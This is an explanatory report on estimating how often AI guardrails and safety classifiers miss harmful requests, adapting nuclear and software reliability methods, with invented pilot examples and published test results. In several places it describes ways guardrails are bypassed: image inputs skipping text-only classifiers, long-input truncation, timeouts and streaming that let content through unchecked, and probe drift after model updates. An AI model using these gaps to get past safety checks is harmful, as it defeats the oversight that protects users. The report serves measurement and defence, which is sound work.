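# Estimating failure rates of AI guardrails and classifiers from limited operational data

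## What a guardrail's failure rate is and why the data are scarce

A guardrail is a check, separate from the main model of an AI system, that should block or flag harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Some guardrails are small trained classifiers. Others are language models with a prompt describing what to look for, or plain rules such as a list of forbidden commands. A chatbot may have one guardrail on incoming messages and another on its answers. Any guardrail can let harmful material through, and people who rely on one need to know how often it does. Operators can count failures in use, but most have recorded few cases where the guardrail should have acted, and even fewer where they know it failed. Most methods for dealing with this shortage come from nuclear engineers and software reliability researchers, who have worked with similarly scarce data for decades.

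*CT0* (2026) presents a model for cybersecurity work that can also screen requests. Its developers tested the screen on 2,210 requests from WildJailbreak, a public test set of requests worded to mislead safety filters. The screen let through 69 of the 2,000 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 30 of the 210 harmless ones.

Each harmful request here is a *demand*, meaning one occasion on which the guardrail ought to act. The 69 that got through are *misses*. The 30 wrongly flagged requests are *false blocks*, meaning interventions against something harmless. The *miss rate* is the probability that the guardrail misses a demand drawn from stated conditions of use. Reliability engineers call it the probability of failure on demand. On this test set the screen missed 69 of 2,000 demands, or about 3.5%. The harmless requests do not affect that figure because they are not demands. All of these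 counts depend on a *reference judgement*, the procedure for deciding which cases were really harmful, and that procedure can produce errors.

A guardrail's miss rate also depends on its threshold. CT0 has a faster first stage that scores each request in about 8 milliseconds and flags it if the score passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.3, this stage missed 11.1% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cut the misses to 4.5% but raised the false flags to 16.2%. A guardrail that blocked everything would miss nothing, so a miss rate means little without the threshold and the false-block rate.

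### The same guardrail under different conditions of use

A guardrail's failure rate depends heavily on the "stated conditions of use" in the definition. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) gives an extreme example by testing text-only guardrails on harmful requests sent as text and as images. Two of these classifiers blocked 0 of 100 harmful requests sent as images, because the pixels never reached them. Both worked normally on text, blocking harmful requests at rates 87 and 80 percentage points higher than ordinary harmless ones. Giving either classifier a single miss rate therefore requires specifying what share of harmful requests arrive as images.

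The *operational profile* supplies that information. It lists the kinds of demand that occur in use and how often each occurs. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the share of all demands that belongs to each kind, and m₁, m₂ and so on for the probability of a miss on each kind. The miss rate q is then

q = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

Suppose that a guardrail misses 3% of harmful requests in text and all of those in images. With invented shares for the two channels:

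- 95% text, 5% images: q = 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.0785, or about 8%
- 80% text, 20% images: q = 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.224, or about 22%

The guardrail is the same in both lines. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a finer-grained version of the formula, taken from software reliability. It assigns each possible individual demand a 1 if the system fails on it and a 0 if it does not, weights each value by how often that demand occurs, and adds up the results. Grouping similar demands turns the ones and zeros into the probabilities m₁, m₂ and so on.

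A collection of known failures therefore does not show how often a guardrail fails in use. Zhao separates testing that looks for faults, which deliberately favours hard and suspicious cases, from testing that estimates how often failures will occur in use. He cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. A list of 100 prompts that defeat a guardrail has the same limitation, since users may type some of them daily and others never. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a model's internal activations, states that its test sets expose failures on particular uses and do not estimate rates in natural traffic.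 The 3.5% miss rate for CT0 does not estimate that rate either, because it was measured under the profile of WildJailbreak, where more than nine in ten requests are harmful and all are adversarial.

A miss rate measures reliability, which Zhao distinguishes from safety and security. Reliability concerns whether a system performs its required service under stated conditions. Safety concerns freedom from intolerable harm, so it depends on what happens after a miss: the main model may refuse anyway, or the user may already know the answer. Security concerns protection against threats, including deliberate attacks. An attacker who learns that images get through will send images, which shifts the operational profile towards the guardrail's weakest point. A low miss rate in ordinary use is therefore evidence for a safety or security argument, but is not sufficient on its own.

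### An invented pilot, and what its counts can tell

This example and its numbers are invented. A company that sells laboratory supplies puts a chatbot on its website. An input classifier should block any conversation in which the user seeks help with making a dangerous substance. Before the full launch, the company runs a six-week pilot in which people review every conversation, blocked or not. Of the 40,000 conversations, the reviewers judge 120 harmful. The classifier blocked 117 of these and missed 3. It also blocked 400 of the 39,880 harmless conversations. After the pilot, the company can no longer afford full review, and its staff read only blocked conversations and those that draw a complaint.

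The pilot's false-block rate is only 1%, but 400 of the classifier's 517 blocks were of harmless conversations. Harmless traffic outnumbers harmful traffic by more than 300 to 1, and *The Entanglement Wall* points out that more harmless traffic means more false blocks when the false-block rate is fixed.

The simplest estimate of the miss rate is the *sample proportion*, misses divided by demands, which here is 3/120, or 2.5%. A second pilot with the same classifier and the same kind of users might easily produce one miss, or six. An *upper bound* accounts for this variation by giving a value that the miss rate is unlikely to exceed, at a stated level of confidence. For 3 misses in 120 demands, the 95% upper bound is about 6.3%, because a classifier with a true miss rate of 6.3% would have only a 5% chance of three or fewer misses. The calculation assumes that the 120 conversations are independent,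 which would be wrong if one persistent user had started thirty of them.

Upper bounds matter most when the count is zero, because the sample proportion is then also zero, which is not a credible estimate of the true rate. *BACGUARD* (2026) gives an example for false blocks, using a guardrail that stops users of a web application from reaching data they aren't allowed to see. Its developers generated 1,732 harmless requests, saw no blocks, and reported that the false-block rate is at most 0.22% with 95% confidence. The one-sided method behind the 6.3% above would give 0.17%. Reasonable methods differ by about this much, so a bound should be reported with the name of its method. The bound covers simulated users of three target applications, and the project's trials with a real browser found endpoints missing from its synthetic data.

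A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each possible miss rate is, judged without the system's own records. The company might know that similar classifiers have tended to miss between 1% and 10% of demands, and give most of the probability to that range. The counts from the pilot then shift and narrow the distribution. With 120 demands the prior still has some influence on the estimate, and with five it would largely determine the estimate, so much of the difficulty in estimating from scarce data is justifying the prior.

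### Where the methods come from, and the scale engineers use

Quantified risk assessment of this kind goes back to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system by breaking it into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining them. That approach needs a failure probability for every pump and valve, and many of those parts seldom fail. The commission later issued a manual on obtaining such numbers, the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003). Software reliability researchers added the operational profile and the statistics of systems that fail through design faults instead of wear.

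The third source is IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, whose first part is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The standard grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, and sets a numerical target for each level. The middle columns below follow the summary in Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). The last column comes from IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries (IEC, 2003), and gives the factor by which a function at that level reduces risk when it acts on demand.

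| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |

The table has two failure columns because protective systems differ in how often they are needed. Engineers rate a system that faces at most one demand a year, such as a household smoke alarm, by its probability of failure on demand. They rate systems needed more often by dangerous failures per hour. The hypothetical classifier receives about three harmful conversations a day, so it is a "high demand" system under the standard.

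Whether a guardrail meets SIL 1 can depend on whether its failures are counted per demand or per hour. A miss rate of 2.5% per demand lies inside the SIL 1 band, but three misses in six weeks (1,008 hours) come to about 0.003 an hour, some 300 times the SIL 1 ceiling for hourly rates. The hourly rate depends on both the quality of the guardrail and the number of harmful requests people send. The miss rate per demand measures the guardrail alone, and it can be multiplied by the expected number of demands per hour when a risk calculation needs an hourly rate.

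For comparison, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 0.1 as the typical probability that a human operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action on demand, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care may achieve. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, compare the integrity levels with the best image classifiers of the time, which erred on about 1% of a standard test set even when a correct answer anywhere in their top five guesses counted as a success. CT0's 3.5% is of a similar size. Only the sizes are comparable, because an integrity level also brings requirements for design, testing and maintenance, none of which a benchmark count satisfies. IEC cautions, in a note to the 2003 tables, that many systematic causes of failure can only be assessed qualitatively. A classifier's misses are largely systematic, since it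 tends to fail on the same kinds of input each time, so applying methods for valves to classifiers relies on an analogy that nobody has yet validated from end to end. Zhao, who argues for applying the reliability tradition to language models, calls validating his own programme an open research task.

### Who wants such numbers for AI

Regulators have begun to ask for risk estimates without saying how to make them. In a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues note that the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model risks using "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish the assessments along with their mitigation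 protocols. Jackson and colleagues write that current practice cannot support quantitative evaluation of how well mitigations work. Guardrails are one kind of mitigation, and a guardrail's miss rate is the most direct measure of how well it works.

Existing risk models can already use a guardrail's miss rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and the resulting harm. Where a guardrail stands in the way, getting past it is one step of the sequence, and the miss rate is the natural estimate of that step's probability. The paper also cites a safety-case framework by Barrett and others that combines evidence about threats with evidence about the effectiveness of safeguards on a model's programming interface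 into one overall estimate. The paper's own method relies on structured expert judgement for most steps because historical data are lacking.

It is less clear how precise such estimates can be, and some researchers doubt that they are meaningful at all. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that standard failure-rate calculations are insufficient for modern AI, whose behaviour is opaque and changes with fine-tuning and new releases. They prefer broad bands, each spanning an order of magnitude. Their objection concerns general-purpose systems, which can fail in open-ended ways. A guardrail has one stated job, and people can in principle count the demands on it, so it seems better suited to standard calculations than the model it guards. Even so, the counts may justify only a band one order of magnitude wide.

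### Why the counts are small

Harmful requests are a small part of most traffic. In the invented pilot, reviewers read 40,000 conversations to find 120 demands. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 demands with no misses. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the lower limit of the SIL 2 band, it needs about 3,000 such demands. At the pilot's pace, collecting them would take 25 pilots, or nearly three years of reading every conversation. Completed harms are even scarcer, and Murray and colleagues find little data on realised harm that can be linked directly to AI systems.

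Misses are also hard to notice. A user may complain when the classifier blocks a harmless question, but a user who gets the harmful answer they asked for has no reason to. Industrial plants have some protection against this problem. HSE expects protection systems to indicate both that a demand has occurred and that the necessary action followed, and a pressure gauge can show that a relief valve should have opened even if it stayed shut. In the invented company's chatbot, the same classifier both recognises the demand and responds to it, so a miss looks like any harmless conversation in the log. Once full review ends with the pilot, most misses will leave no other trace.

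The available evidence can soon become outdated. Zhao warns that a change in software, configuration or environment can invalidate an earlier reliability claim, and developers often change guardrails by retraining a classifier, moving a threshold or rewording a prompt. The users also change, which changes the operational profile. If the company retrains its classifier the month after the pilot, its records of the 120 demands are for a guardrail it no longer runs. It could still use them as partial evidence, but would have to argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one.

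Engineers with too little failure data of their own usually borrow from others, but published records for guardrails are scarce. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were concerned about reporting biases, including developers' tendency to highlight positive examples and leave out failures. They also found that incident records often show that something happened but lack the detail needed to determine what the AI system did. The counts for CT0 and BACGUARD are public and clear, but they come from a benchmark and from generated traffic. To calculate a comparable classifier's failure rate in live use, a company would need the number of misses and the total number of demands, which is harder to find.

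## Defining the component, the demand and the failure before counting

Before counting misses and demands, analysts have to decide which parts belong to the guardrail, how it can fail, what makes up one demand, and how bad a malfunction must be to count as a failure. Two analysts who decide these things differently will get different failure rates from the same log, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

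### The component boundary

The *component boundary* is the list of parts whose failure counts as failure of the guardrail. Nuclear engineers write such lists for ordinary hardware. In the tables of the handbook by Atwood and colleagues, a motor-driven pump includes its motor, lubrication system and the circuit breaker that supplies its power, and a motor-operated valve includes its motor and breaker. The data sheet on automatic bus transfer switches from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory (INL, 2007) opens with the boundary (the switch alone) and the failure mode (it fails to operate).

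The component's boundary has to be defined before its failures are counted. Suppose one database treats breakers as part of the pump and records 4 pump failures in 1,000 demands, 3 of them caused by breakers. Another lists breakers separately and records 1 pump failure in 1,000 demands. Combining the two gives 5 failures in 2,000 demands, or 0.25%, which is wrong both for a pump with its breaker (0.4%) and for a pump without one (0.1%). If the analyst's risk model has a separate entry for breakers, the calculation will also count some breaker failures twice.

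For a guardrail, the list should cover at least the model weights, the threshold, any policy text that defines what a prompted model should block, the rule for cutting off long inputs, and the action that follows a flag. Changing any of the others can alter the miss rate even if the weights stay the same. For example, a classifier that reads only the first 500 words of a message will miss a harmful request that starts at word 600.

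Commercial guardrails differ in these parts. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on language models sold through Azure, the company's cloud service. The filter grades content as safe, low, medium or high in severity. For some hosted models, it blocks text rated medium or higher and images rated low or higher by default. WSO2, a software vendor, lets customers call Microsoft's classification service from WSO2's own gateway, with separate thresholds and error handling for requests and responses. Two companies could therefore use the same classifier but record failures of different guardrails.

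A component boundary can also be too coarse. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to assessing events at power plants, gives the example of a diesel generator with two redundant starter motors inside its boundary. If one motor fails and the generator still starts, the generator has not failed, so the count leaves out the motor's failure. The same would happen if a guardrail had two classifiers that could each block a request, and one missed a request that the other blocked. Logging each part's failures separately would preserve this information, even when only failures of the whole are counted.

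Zhao recommends that assessors record the version of the service and, separately, the version of the procedure that judges its outputs. A new judging procedure can change the measured failure rate even when the service has not changed.

The laboratory supplier in the invented pilot defines the component as the classifier's weights, its threshold, its cut-off rule for long inputs and the code that stops a flagged conversation. It excludes the chatbot and the service that extracts text from files users upload.

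### Ways to fail

A pump can fail to start, or it can start and then fail to run. Nuclear risk models give each of these *failure modes* its own probability, and NRC analysts have to match every recorded failure with the right one. A guardrail has at least five:

- **Wrong pass:** it examines a harmful request and lets it through.
- **False block:** it stops something harmless.
- **Late decision:** it flags harmful content after the user has received some of it.
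- **Unavailable:** it is down or too slow, and the request proceeds without a check.
- **Not called:** the system never sends the request to it.

All of these except the false block can produce a miss. Microsoft's documentation shows that the last three can happen. When an application streams an answer, the user receives each segment as the model completes it, so some text may arrive before the filter stops the rest. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The reply still carries the ordinary success code, so developers find out only if they check a separate field for an error message. The filter also does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech.

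Splitting misses by mode helps when data are scarce. Let u be the probability that the guardrail does not run on a demand, and m the probability that it wrongly passes a harmful request when it does run. Leaving late decisions aside, the miss rate is

q = u + (1 − u)m

With u at 0.5% and m at 2.5%, q is 3.0%. An outage affects harmless and harmful conversations alike, so the company can estimate u from all 40,000 conversations in its pilot and needs the 120 harmful ones only for m. This doesn't work if harmful requests are more likely to time out, as they could be if attackers send unusually long messages.

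### What counts as one demand

A demand could be a message, a conversation, a user or a whole attack campaign, in which several people pursue the same goal. The table below comes from an invented log of one month at a different company. A unit counts as missed if at least one harmful message in it got through.

| Unit | Harmful units in the log | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 200 | 10 | 5% |
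| Conversation | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| User | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Campaign | 5 | 3 | 60% |

All four rates are correct, but they measure different things, and an analyst can't reliably calculate one from another. Users sent an average of ten harmful messages each. If every user had sent exactly ten, and each message had an independent 5% chance of getting through, about 40% of users would have succeeded at least once. In the log, only 30% did, because some users got several messages through and others got none.

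The right unit is the one that the risk calculation uses. If an analyst expects five campaigns a month and multiplies that by the 5% rate for messages, the result is one successful campaign every four months, but the log contains three in a single month. The analyst also has to define where a unit begins and ends. In Zhao's example of a customer-support chatbot, a conversation starts with a new billing dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to staff or leaves, or when the conversation reaches a fixed length limit.

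The same problem affects published tests. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually report an *attack success rate*, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies use this term for different quantities, including the success rate of single attempts and the success rate when only the best of many attempts counts. They liken comparing such rates to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

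Two systems can even have the same single-attempt rate but very different best-of-many rates. Suppose an attacker tries ten harmful prompts against each system. Against the first, one prompt always works and the other nine never do. Against the second, every prompt has a 10% chance of working on each attempt. Both systems have a single-attempt rate of 10%. After ten independent attempts with each prompt, the attacker will have succeeded with 10% of the prompts against the first system and, on average, about 65% against the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related pattern in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. As they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the average single-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the distribution of success rates across prompts changed greatly.

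An attack success rate usually covers more of the system than a guardrail's miss rate does. If the guardrail passes a harmful request and the main model refuses it, the attack fails, but the guardrail has still missed the request.

### How bad a malfunction must be

The NRC sorts malfunctions into three classes from the handbook by Atwood and colleagues. The classes describe how much of its function a component has lost, so a "catastrophic" failure does not necessarily hurt anyone. The guardrail counterparts here are analogies.

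A *catastrophic* failure requires repair or replacement before the component works again. The closest counterpart is a software release that disconnects the classifier, so that every conversation passes until someone restores it. An ordinary wrong pass fits this definition less well, since the classifier may block the next harmful request without repair. It still counts as a failure, because the classifier entirely failed to perform its function on that demand.

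A *degraded* component still works but may not do enough, or is more likely to fail. NRC analysts may raise its failure probability or change what the system needs in order to succeed. For example, if one of three pumps was enough and a pump then loses some flow, they may require two. A similar degradation in a guardrail could be a change that makes the classifier read only the first half of long messages. Each harmful request that gets through because of the change counts as a miss, but the change itself does not. Analysts decide during screening whether to include records from that period in the estimate.

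An *incipient* failure leaves performance largely intact but shows signs of a developing fault. An example would be a classifier whose response time is slowly rising towards the timeout limit.

A malfunction counts as a failure only if it defeats the function assumed in the risk model. NRC describes a pump that delivers 500 gallons a minute when the plant's rules require 600. If 500 is enough for the job in the risk model, the pump has not failed. A generator that takes 20 seconds to start and pick up its load, when the rules allow 10, may be reportable to the regulator and still count as a success. NRC also warns that "inoperable" is a regulatory term and that an inoperable component may still be able to do its job. For the invented supplier, the function is to block a harmful conversation before any of the requested help can reach the user. Breaking an internal rule on response time does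 not by itself defeat that function.

Zhao uses "severity" differently, to describe the consequences of a failure. His example claim about the support chatbot covers only failures of "severity 3 or higher", such as disclosing private account details. A company could likewise restrict its miss rate to requests about substances that can kill. That would leave fewer demands to count. The company should set the cut-off before looking at the results, so that nobody picks the one that gives the lowest rate.

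### Assigning a failure to a component

Each failure should enter the risk model once. If the model has no entry for a support system, such as the compressed air that operates a plant's valves, NRC analysts count that system's failures as failures of the equipment it serves.

It is often unclear which component of an AI system acted. A customer of Microsoft's service had switched off the content filters, but the chatbot kept refusing requests. Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, replied that the refusals probably came from the model itself. Anyone who attributes such refusals to the guardrail will report too few misses.

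The following five entries, all invented, come from the laboratory supplier's log after the pilot:

1. A user asks how to make a toxic gas. The classifier passes the message, the chatbot refuses, and the user complains about the refusal. This is a miss. The refusal prevented harm, but the chatbot lies outside the boundary, so its success belongs elsewhere in the risk model.
2. A user uploads a file that contains a harmful request. The text-extraction service sends an empty page to the classifier and the full text to the chatbot, which answers. The extraction service is at fault. The company should charge the event to the classifier only if its risk model has no entry for that service.
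3. The classifier takes two seconds to block a harmful conversation, although the company's own limit is one. By then the user has received a greeting and nothing else. This is an incipient failure and does not count as a miss.
4. The classifier times out and the conversation continues unchecked. The user was asking about delivery charges. The event belongs in the estimate of u, the probability that the classifier does not run, but it is not a miss because there was no demand.
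5. A parent writes that the chatbot "told my son how to make something nasty". The message gives no date or user name, and staff cannot find the conversation. The company does not know whether the request was harmful or whether the classifier ever saw it.

Analysts also need a rule for counting repeated failures. NRC allows them to count several failures of one component within a short time as a single failure if a botched repair of the first caused the rest. If a faulty patch caused a classifier to miss 20 harmful conversations in an afternoon, all 20 would count as misses in a per-conversation rate, but they would not be independent because they shared a cause.

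A prompted guardrail may pass a request the first time and block it on replay. NRC counts a failure on a real demand even if nobody can reproduce it, and the same rule suits guardrails whose output varies from run to run.

### When one event is in doubt

The fifth entry cannot be classified, and leaving it out would amount to deciding that the classifier worked. According to NRC, analysts usually treat an event of unknown severity as a complete failure, which is reasonable if this barely changes the result. If it changes the result a lot, they should state the assumption, and they can include their doubt in the calculation as a source of uncertainty.

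The difference this makes depends mainly on the number of other failures. Suppose the company has 120 demands and the parent's complaint is the only possible miss. Counting it as a miss raises the 95% upper bound on the miss rate from 2.5% to 3.9%, an increase of more than half. If the company had already recorded ten misses, an eleventh would raise the bound only from 13.7% to 14.7%, an increase of about 7%.

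A company that needs the bound to be below 3% would therefore meet or fail its target depending on how it counted one vague complaint. With ten certain misses, it would fail either way, and the complaint would hardly be worth investigating. Guardrails with few recorded demands usually have few recorded misses, so the company should try to trace the conversation before it calculates anything. If it can't trace the conversation, it can report both bounds and say which event accounts for the difference.

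## Deciding which demands and failures to exclude

A guardrail's log will contain records that have little to do with real use. Staff try out the classifier before a release, monitoring software sends it test messages, and some traffic may have gone through an older version. *Screening* means removing records that do not represent the conditions the estimate is meant to cover. If a log has only a few misses, removing one or two can change the estimate more than any choice of statistical method.

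### What a record has to resemble

Nuclear analysts count a demand if it resembles a real one. Plants test their standby pumps far more often than emergencies call on them, so excluding every test would leave almost nothing to count. In their handbook, Atwood and colleagues recommend including tests that closely mimic real demands. A test that starts a pump and runs it at full flow would qualify, but one that only switches the motor on and off would not, because it doesn't show whether the pump can deliver water. In its guidelines for nuclear data analysis, EPRI (2013), the research institute of the US electricity industry, similarly advises analysts to exclude a failure that the test caused, or that could only happen under test conditions, if those conditions go beyond what a real demand would normally involve.

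An excluded demand has to leave both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a log holds n demands with x misses, and the analyst removes a group of d demands that contains f misses. The estimate changes from x/n to

(x − f) / (n − d)

Excluding a group of demands and its misses lowers the estimated miss rate if the group's own miss rate, f/d, is higher than the overall rate, x/n, and raises it if the group's rate is lower. In an invented log of 200 demands with 10 misses, 100 of the demands are tests, which account for 8 of the misses. Correctly removing the tests from both counts leaves 2 misses in 100 demands, or 2%. An analyst who subtracts only the 8 misses gets 2 in 200, or 1%, and one who subtracts only the 100 demands gets 10 in 100, or 10%.

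Tests that the guardrail always passes can distort the estimate just as badly. Operators often send a guardrail a known harmful message at intervals to confirm that it is running. Suppose the invented laboratory supplier had sent the same message every hour during its six-week pilot, and the classifier had blocked it all 1,008 times. Adding these tests to the pilot's 120 demands would cut the estimated miss rate from 2.5% to under 0.3%, moving it from the SIL 1 band into SIL 2, even though the tests only showed that the classifier could block that one message.

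The hourly messages are still good evidence about outages if they take the same route through the system as customers' messages. The company can use them to estimate u, the probability that the classifier does not run, and exclude them from the estimate of m, the probability that it wrongly passes a harmful request. Screening therefore has to be separate for each failure mode.

### Tests that follow a repair

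Engineers usually test a component again after repairing it. The failure that led to the repair has already been counted, so EPRI advises against counting it again if the same problem recurs in the test while the repair order is still open. Analysts also exclude a new problem if the maintenance may have caused it. They count a failure in such a test only if it is clearly a different problem and could just as easily have happened on a real demand under similar conditions. They also check that the demand count excludes the extra demands from these tests. EPRI wrote this advice for analysts working to the US standard for nuclear risk assessment. ASME, the engineering society that publishes the standard, has since issued a revised edition (ASME, 2024), so anyone who has to comply with it should check the current wording on post-maintenance tests.

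The same reasoning applies to guardrails. A developer who patches a classifier will rerun the missed prompt until the classifier blocks it. The final block does not count as a success that offsets the original miss, because the developer would have kept working until it happened.

EPRI's rules can count a failure from a test while excluding the successes from similar tests, which raises the estimated failure rate. This hardly matters for a plant with hundreds of ordinary demands on record, but if a classifier's log contains only one miss, adding a second from a test would double the estimate. A company that counts such a miss should also count the comparable tests that the classifier passed.

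EPRI treats a failure that nobody can repeat as a potential failure at most, which is less strict than the NRC's rule. The NRC's rule suits guardrails better, because a guardrail that lets a prompt through 30% of the time will usually block it on the second try.

### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability

Red-team prompts and most staff tests differ from real demands because people write them to make the guardrail fail. Zhao compares testing for faults to driving practice, and testing for reliability to a driving exam. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, so the learner's error rate in those lessons is a poor guide to their error rate in ordinary driving. Testing for reliability may find fewer new faults, but it gives stronger evidence about how often the system will fail in use.

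Some of the faults in Adams's study of IBM software would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running on one machine. Nobody would find such a fault by watching a single machine, and any one customer can almost ignore it. But 5,000 installations of the same product will together run into it about once a year, and the developers will hear about it.

The wordings that a red team finds can be rare in real use. If an analyst added 100 of them to the log as misses, the estimated failure rate would be far too high, and if the analyst added them as successful blocks after the developers had fixed the classifier, it would be far too low.

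Whether to count a test depends more on its purpose than on who ran it. Attempts by a company's chemists to get past the classifier at the company's request should be excluded, but an employee's tests can be included if they resubmit a random sample of past harmful requests from customer traffic, since these closely resemble real demands. Excluded attack tests can still be useful if an analyst knows how often each kind of attack occurs in use and reweights the results accordingly.

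Analysts must also recognise which records come from tests. EPRI warns that a plant's computer records do not readily distinguish tests from real operation, and suggests identifying tests by their regular intervals and typical durations. A chatbot company can avoid the problem by giving testers separate accounts, so that a chemist testing the chatbot from home with a few dangerous questions is not mistaken for a customer.

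### Repeated attempts from one account

A user who rewords the same harmful request 15 times has made 15 real demands, so an analyst cannot exclude them as unrealistic. But the outcomes are not independent. If the classifier recognises the topic, it will probably block all 15 attempts. The last 14 blocks then add little evidence beyond the first, although the usual formula for an upper bound on the failure rate counts each one as independent.

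This can matter even when the dependence is weak. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate worst-case reliability claims assuming that demands are independent. They cite earlier work in which Salako and Zhao used a model that allows successive outcomes to be correlated and found that small departures from independence can significantly affect such claims.

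As EPRI notes, the US nuclear standard counts failures in quick succession as one if a single, repetitive problem caused them. For a guardrail, the analyst has to merge repeated blocked attempts as well as repeated failures. Merging only the failures would bias the estimated failure rate downwards, because a user who was blocked 14 times would still contribute 14 successes.

Analysts can keep only the first harmful conversation from each account, which gives the miss rate for a first attempt. They can also treat the whole account as one demand and record a miss if any attempt got through, which gives the proportion of harmful users who eventually succeed. The second figure is at least as high as the first for the same accounts, and it is better for calculating risk when a single harmful answer is enough to cause damage.

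### Records from before a change

Atwood and colleagues advise considering whether to drop a plant's break-in period, when failures may be unusually frequent. Software does not wear in, but a chatbot's first weeks can also be unusual because staff are adjusting thresholds and some users are testing the new tool. A company should exclude those weeks only if it wants an estimate for routine use. If it plans to launch the chatbot in ten more countries, each launch may bring the same kind of traffic, so the early records are its most relevant data.

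Atwood and colleagues also recognise that records from before a design change may remain valid in part. For a guardrail, which records remain valid depends on what changed. If the laboratory supplier replaces the service that extracts text from uploaded files, its records of typed conversations are unaffected. If it moves the threshold and has kept the classifier's scores, it can still use the old requests by applying the new threshold to them and updating any outcomes that change.

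A new model is harder to deal with because nobody can work out its decisions from the old scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to guardrail probes when the main model underneath them changes. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and scores each prompt. They trained each probe on one version of a public language model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then moved the probe and threshold, unchanged, to the next version.

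Shire and Kim tested 16 updates, two of them on a second set of prompts, making 18 comparisons. In 10 comparisons, the probe flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts after the update. In one, it flagged half as many or fewer, and in the other seven the change was smaller. In the largest increase, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

The table shows six of the comparisons. Each miss rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the probe did not flag, calculated from the detection rates Shire and Kim report.

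| Update of the main model | Harmless prompts flagged, after ÷ before | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 60.4% | 20.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 29.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 22.7% | 16.1% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 26.8% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 25.7% | 30.3% |
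| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 26.2% | 63.5% |

In the last row, a company relying on its old records would have believed the probe missed about a quarter of harmful prompts, when it now missed nearly two-thirds. In the first row, the miss rate fell only because the probe was flagging many more prompts of every kind.

The AUROC, the usual summary of a classifier's quality, would not have revealed either change. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. The update shifts and stretches the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, which preserves their order but changes which prompts score above the fixed threshold.

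Resetting the threshold does not make the old records of misses valid again. When Shire and Kim reset it using stored harmless prompts, the false-block rate returned to its 1% target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. But the miss rate for the first Mistral update on the second set of prompts was then 37.4%, up from 28.7% before the update.

Some changes had much smaller effects. Running the same Mistral model on a different type of graphics processor left the rate of false blocks within 0.3% of its earlier value. Fine-tuning that model on general instructions raised the probe's detection rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, while fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety training dataset, raised it by 11 to 27 points. Safety updates to the main model may therefore invalidate the guardrail's records more than other updates do.

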